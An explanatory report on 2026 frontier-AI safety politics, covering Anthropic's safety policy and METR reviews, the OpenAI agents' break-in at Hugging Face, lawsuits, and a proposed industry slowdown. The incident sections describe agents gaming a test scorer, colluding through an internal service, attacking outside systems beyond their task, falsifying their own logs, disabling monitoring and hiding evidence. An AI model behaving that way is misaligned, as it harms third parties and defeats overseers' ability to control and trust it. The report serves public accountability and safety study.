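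Amodei says competition for staff drives much of this. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Competitors can also use safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

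The safety policy is the best evidence for the argument. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had done so by 2026. Lawmakers then drew on these frameworks for rules such as California's SB 53. Other companies did copy the policy, but the pause letter had put them under public pressure in the same year, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to Anthropic. The evidence about recruits is weaker because it comes from Anthropic's chief executive, whose company benefits from the story.

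The companies' safety policies have much in common. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties security and deployment measures to "critical capability levels". OpenAI also said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is close to Anthropic's 2024 exception, so Anthropic was not the only company to make its caution depend on its competitors.

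Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for staying in front. A slightly slower Anthropic would lose some of its influence but would also do less to accelerate everyone else.

Companies can also copy a rival's weaker safety commitments as easily as its stronger ones. If the Race to the Top is as strong as Amodei thinks, Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment should have made it easier for rivals to drop theirs. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, thinks the pressure to weaken safety is the stronger force. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company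 to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging.

In October, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin made the case against Anthropic by listing its recent actions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the new safety policy, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money: supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological requests very strictly, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He called the computing deals ordinary business and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

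Both lists can be accurate. On Amodei's theory, the computing deals also serve safety, because they keep Anthropic at the frontier. The theory is hard to test against the company's behaviour, since growth and restraint both count as evidence for it. A better test is whether Anthropic's models are safer, but outsiders have to judge that largely from what the company shows them.

### What METR could confirm

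In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its weapons classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It rated the risk from automated AI research as "low" too, although its models had become too capable for its best tests of this risk.

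Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It also argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. If they are misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophes.

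METR, an evaluation group, reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

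The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. A more capable successor may also be safe if the current model is well aligned or well guarded, but if the model is safe because it cannot yet do much damage, the next improvement could remove that protection. Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, so METR's agreement is weak evidence of how safe they will be a year later.

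METR had been more critical in the spring, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). In November, with far more access to internal data, METR agreed that this risk had been low in July. However, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

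METR had extra access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. This is a sensible aim for a company worried about a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement where it used to rely on Anthropic's.

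Some people don't think METR is independent enough to act as a check on Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. Benton announced in September that he would be joining METR from Anthropic. These ties have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings, so the objection about authority is more serious, because Anthropic decides what to do when METR publicly disagrees about a threshold.

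More authority would not solve the whole problem. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. METR has to judge both the evidence and how much evidence is enough, without the kind of established rules that financial auditors use.

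An outside reviewer can check some promises much better than others. Anyone can see that Anthropic published its Risk Report and that it removed the pause. Checking its monitoring requires inside access, and even a reviewer with that access cannot yet confirm that a model is aligned. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. Benton wants companies to undergo independent assessments against minimum standards and to report safety incidents and near-misses, because a company could now lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

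## The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and trust in developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out long tasks on its own. Nobody had asked these agents to attack an outside company. OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in until a week after it ended, and Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion by then. The case is evidence about whether companies can control the models they are testing, while Anthropic's policy is evidence about whether they keep their promises.

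### How a test turned into an attack

OpenAI said in an August 2026 technical report that it had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, which should have isolated it from the internet and other agents.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task requires.

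Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Some found they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software. Roughly 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files and to divide up the work of cheating.

About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to generate the code that would prove success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

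Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Training may partly explain this, since about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

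Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small false entries in about 7% of the records they examined. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. But the records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it would mislead them about it. Their account of the agents' reasoning is therefore less certain than the break-in itself, which both companies documented separately.

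### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving each other notes, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the internal software service, and shut it down. |
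| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests with new restrictions. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

OpenAI wrote that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood in early July how significant the agents' messages were. It conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

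An intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems triggered the alert of 19 July. Agents had gained administrator-level control of those systems and may have exposed a limited part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. Some of the agents ran on a different internal model, which reused keys that earlier agents had left behind. Shutting down one badly behaved model may therefore not be enough if other models can use what it leaves behind. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

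Some OpenAI employees had been worried about security for months. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026, also carried by Business Standard) reports that two of them emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Outside researchers also told the newspaper that they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

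If the newspaper described the emails fairly, executives put a release date ahead of a warning about monitoring, and poor monitoring later let the attack on Hugging Face go unnoticed. Race dynamics would work this way inside a company, though the emails don't show that anyone foresaw the attack.

In October, three fired OpenAI employees said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

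### Anthropic's disclosures and other companies' incidents

Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which their models escaped test environments and attacked other computers without the companies knowing, according to Phoenix's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's investigation. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

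On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents from its own tests and internal use. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

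Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than earlier ones, including some in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In a separate assessment of those exercises, it had stressed that each case involved a single agent that stuck to the exercise and never tried to hide what it had done. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

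None of these cases involved anything like 700 agents working together, so Anthropic has grounds for calling them milder. But its reassurance about concealment applies only to the incidents it assessed. In the UK AI Security Institute evaluation that Christiano cited, a Claude agent did hide evidence.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's June alert had also reached people, but they let the test continue.

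### What people concluded from the incident

The AI critic Gary Marcus saw the ignored warnings as the nightmare he had been predicting for three years. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) blamed OpenAI for being greedy and the government for doing nothing to stop it. He wanted the board to replace OpenAI's management.

The facts are strong evidence that self-regulation failed at OpenAI. Staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and the company resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its services. The facts are weaker evidence that a government would have done better. An agent also attacked an outside platform during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a public body. A rule requiring companies to halt a test after an alert like the one in June might have prevented the break-in, but regulators would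 have had to see the need for it in advance. The incident also gave Amodei an argument for pacing the whole industry.

OpenAI's outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, were more positive, calling the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. It then published an account that embarrassed the company. According to Phoenix, OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release one called GPT-6.1 Astra.

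This is good evidence that outsiders can learn a great deal when a company cooperates. It says less about a company that would rather not be examined, because OpenAI controlled the terms:

- The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the activity in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- Investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or its plans to prevent a repeat.
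- OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cuts they marked.

The investigators also admitted that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices. They stood by their conclusions.

OpenAI also did not disclose everything at once. On 28 July, it said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's own report described agents using stray Hugging Face credentials in May and a different model breaking into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. OpenAI was still investigating at the time of the July statement, so the statement may have been an honest mistake, but anyone who relied on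 it would have thought the problem was much smaller than it was.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted the details of the attack released for others to study.

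People who think the danger is exaggerated can point to how little lasting damage the agents did. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of their 17,600 recorded actions failed. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and some private code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released. OpenAI said the safeguards in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues also thought the missing safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they did not test this.

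The limited damage is poor evidence that the agents could not have done more. They obtained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and used it to look for clues about a test score. Agents with a more destructive aim would have had the same access. Many of the agents' runs also stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not explain. The comparison with public products is little reassurance about the safety of testing, because companies have to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do.

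### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main allegations: that OpenAI created a "public nuisance", which in state law can cover a danger to the public, by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

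Much of the case depends on what OpenAI knew. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The June alert and the employees' emails seem to help him, although OpenAI could have foreseen that agents might misuse an internal service without foreseeing an attack on another company.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions. The disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta support the claim that others share the problem, but they do not refute the allegation that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

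Bonta also used OpenAI's openness against it, citing its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A company that expects this may publish less, which is a reason to make incident reporting compulsory. But a lawsuit can also force a company to hand over evidence that it would not show to invited investigators. Bonta argues that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent.

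In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force changes to how it designs its models.

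## The 2026 plan by AI companies to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the frontier AI companies jointly slow the growth of AI capability. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main rivals, backed him the same day. Under the plan, companies would let outsiders check their safety work and would agree on common limits, which governments would try to extend to rival states. Anthropic committed only to the outside checks.

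### The employees' statement and a resignation

Many of the people who build frontier models had already asked for a way to slow down. Employees of the frontier companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, and it had 1,386 signatures by September. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

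The signatories were asking for the means to slow down, in case the world needed "the option to buy time". People could sign without agreeing on when or whether to use those means. This may explain why so many senior people signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that such an effort would work only if international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

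On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the post, showing 172 million views. Coxon also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. Outsiders can't check what he heard in private, but the July statement shows that concern about losing control was common inside the companies, although its signatories did not endorse his forecast.

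Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon resigned. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply, in which he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Altman also told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). The week before, the company had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

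Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that human-level AI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. In the post, he endorsed the warning but did not commit his company to anything.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it down was fundamentally impossible. He argued that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, contrasts that view with Amodei's September essay, in which he gives two reasons for changing his mind.

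One reason for the plan was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. He thought this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems if it were left unchecked.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

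The July incident is good evidence that a large group of agents can pursue a goal nobody gave them. It is weaker evidence of what such a group could do to the whole internet, because most of the agents' recorded actions failed. Amodei's forecast therefore also depends on his other reason, that capability will keep growing very quickly.

Both of Amodei's reasons explain why speed has become more dangerous, but they don't resolve his own objection from January, because they give no grounds for expecting autocracies to slow down. He deals with that problem by keeping the proposed slowdown mild and trying to preserve the American lead.

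### What Anthropic promised and what it asked of others

Amodei divides the plan into three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

| Step | What it involves | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Outside assessors work inside each frontier company | Anthropic committed itself and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. OpenAI promised to follow. |
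| **Democratic coordination** | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed | A proposal that depended on rivals and, in part, on governments |
| **Global coordination** | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | A request to governments |

Puel called this the first time an AI lab had committed to act alone, though only in a modest way. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was an earlier example, and in some ways a bolder one because it included a promise to pause. The new commitment is meant to let outsiders check whether a company is keeping its promises, including any later promise to slow down, but it does not slow anything by itself.

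### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check that the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the process used to train them.

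Embedded evaluators would see much more than a reviewer who receives a finished model or a report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and question staff directly. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June might have seen the alert that came before the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's staff saw it and let the test continue, so access would have helped only if the evaluator had recognised the danger and persuaded someone to act.

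Anthropic announced its first partner on 18 September, six days after the essay. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would lead work on testing models and their safeguards, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, which had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The team received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

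Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions under their arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's November assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic was heavily redacted, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to say when Anthropic made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly how much is missing.

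Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a commercial interest in those businesses trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

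Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that this comparison leaves out the most important part, which is that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Gyges adds that METR's social ties to AI companies would probably disqualify some of its staff under the rules for financial auditors. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest.

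Karpf is right about the arrangement as it stood in 2026. METR could publish an unwelcome finding, which might embarrass Anthropic or worry its investors, but it could not stop a training run. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In September he asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and in November he included embedded evaluators in an outline for federal legislation. Until such a law passes, Anthropic can change the terms or end the arrangement.

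### Common limits for companies in democracies

As the next step, Amodei wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

The employees' statement explains why Amodei wants companies to slow down together. Competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone. A common limit would ease that pressure, and the embedded evaluators would give each company some assurance that the others were complying. Amodei argues that coordinating their pace would let developers do the safety work without losing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

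However, rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Lawfare published an argument that a coordinated pause might be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. They can both be right, since a company can strengthen its own safeguards without permission but takes a legal risk if it agrees with competitors to limit the pace of development.

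Government support was also uncertain, because President Trump rejected a slowdown within days for fear of losing ground to China.

### What democracies might agree with China

A limit that covered only democracies would leave China free to carry on. Amodei therefore wants the United States and its allies to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". ABC News lists the agreements he had in mind, from the easiest to the hardest:

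1. Countries would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or helping users to produce them.
2. They would test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

A government would give up little by agreeing to ban AI-made biological weapons, because it has its own reasons to keep them away from terrorists. Testing before release would cause delays and let others learn something about a country's best models. A speed limit would restrict the activity most likely to decide who leads, and inspectors would need to know what was happening inside each developer's research programme.

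Amodei argues that even the speed limit, which would slow development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," would give up little strategic advantage, and that it could make AI much safer. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. Those treaties limited the possible destruction but left each country with its deterrent.

A mild limit might be easier to accept than a strict one, as the payoff table for companies A and B helps show in the version where the lone racer gets 2. There, A got 0 if it slowed while B raced, so A had to think B at least 50% likely to slow for slowing to be worthwhile. If a milder limit raised that 0 to 0.5, A would need to think B only about 33% likely to slow. But a milder limit would also make both companies less safe than a strict one, so the payoff of 3 for mutual slowing would probably fall too.

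The comparison with missile treaties is weaker on relative strength, because the later Cold War treaties set roughly equal limits for the two superpowers, whereas Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead. He urged the US government in his essay not to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay within two days.

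Peter Salib, a law professor, believes China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), he argues that the United States should use the threat of throttling as leverage for a mutual deal. On this view, restrictions on China could help secure an agreement if Washington is willing to trade them away, but they give China little reason to slow down if Washington intends to keep them whatever China does. In November, Amodei was still asking for both international coordination and strict export controls.

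### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

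The argument about authoritarian states is strong against a pause by American companies alone, but weaker against one that China also joined and both sides could verify. Amodei may doubt that such an agreement is possible. The argument about benefits applies to any delay, including Amodei's own, so it can only help decide how long a delay should be.

Most of the disagreement is about whether companies can build powerful AI safely. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes him for asserting this optimism more than he argues for it. The promise to stop is also hard to rely on. Anthropic removed its written conditions for a pause from its safety policy in February, so an outsider would have to wait for the company's leaders to change their minds.

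Pacing can include short pauses. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. These steps go further than the September commitment, which covered only evaluators, but are much smaller than the industry-wide halt that the 2023 pause letter proposed.

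### Whether the leading companies would profit

Critics suspected that the companies had found a slowdown that suited them. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, describes several ways in which the leaders could gain:

- Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up.
- Voluntary measures could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.
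- Slower development would let companies concentrate on earning back what they had spent on their existing models.
- A safety slowdown would give them a convenient public explanation if progress was stalling anyway.

The concern about competitors has some basis, because few start-ups could match the hundreds of millions of dollars a year that Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on evaluation. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models and by sharing the cost of evaluators. The chip controls are harder to defend on this point, because they are partly meant to hold back Chinese developers. Amodei openly defends that aim as a way to keep powerful AI out of authoritarian hands.

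The idea that the companies were hiding a plateau is much less convincing. Anthropic had reported in August that its models were too capable for its best tests of automated research, and Amodei was calling for a slowdown because progress had sped up. He went on to outline binding federal rules, which suggests he wasn't trying to avoid regulation, although a company that helps write the rules may get milder ones.

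Karpf's objection is mainly about incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay the share offering. He concludes that the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself.

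OpenAI said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts, but Anthropic went public at $83 a share. Parekh reports that Anthropic's stock rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on news of Amodei's second essay, which described the delay to the company's next model. One morning's trading can't show why investors bought, but it gives no sign that they expected the slowdown to cost Anthropic much.

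Amodei's main reply to doubts about commercial motives is the Race to the Top, his theory that a successful company can push its rivals towards safer practices. Altman's promise to copy the evaluator commitment within hours fits that theory well. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI then gave its evaluators comparable access, which is much harder than promising it.

History offers some support for both sides. The Conversation's article mentions the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep early genetic engineering from getting ahead of what scientists knew about its safety, and Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The AI companies are in a position closer to Boeing's because they are competing for customers and investors as well as scientific credit. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security technology policy official, told the Associated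 Press (in a report carried by ABC News) that AI companies should judge success as airlines do, by arriving on time without crashing. But airlines answer to regulators who can ground their planes, while the evaluators at Anthropic have no such power.

### Whether slowing down is enough

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects instead that the companies would give up too little. He compares them to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. In response to the September essay, he wrote that Amodei's proposal was like slowing to about 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop.

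The time gained depends on how much companies slow down. If the edge is a year away at 90 km/h, slowing to 50 km/h would give the driver nearly ten more months. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If those levels are also a year away at the present pace, companies would have to halve their speed to gain one year and cut it to a third to gain two. They would have to slow down even more if AI-assisted research would otherwise have kept accelerating.

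The comparison leaves out two of Amodei's main points. Others are also developing powerful AI, and he fears what would happen if an authoritarian state got there first. He also expects researchers to use the extra time to study current models and learn where the danger lies. Slowing down makes sense if they can learn enough before they reach that danger. Häggström's conclusion follows more easily if alignment is so hard that an extra year or two would make little difference.

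Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the November essay a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined effort to negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

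Amodei and Lifland both want to talk to China and avoid losing to it. Lifland would accept the drawbacks of a pause before any deal, in the hope of getting one, whereas Amodei would continue development at a slower pace while governments negotiate.

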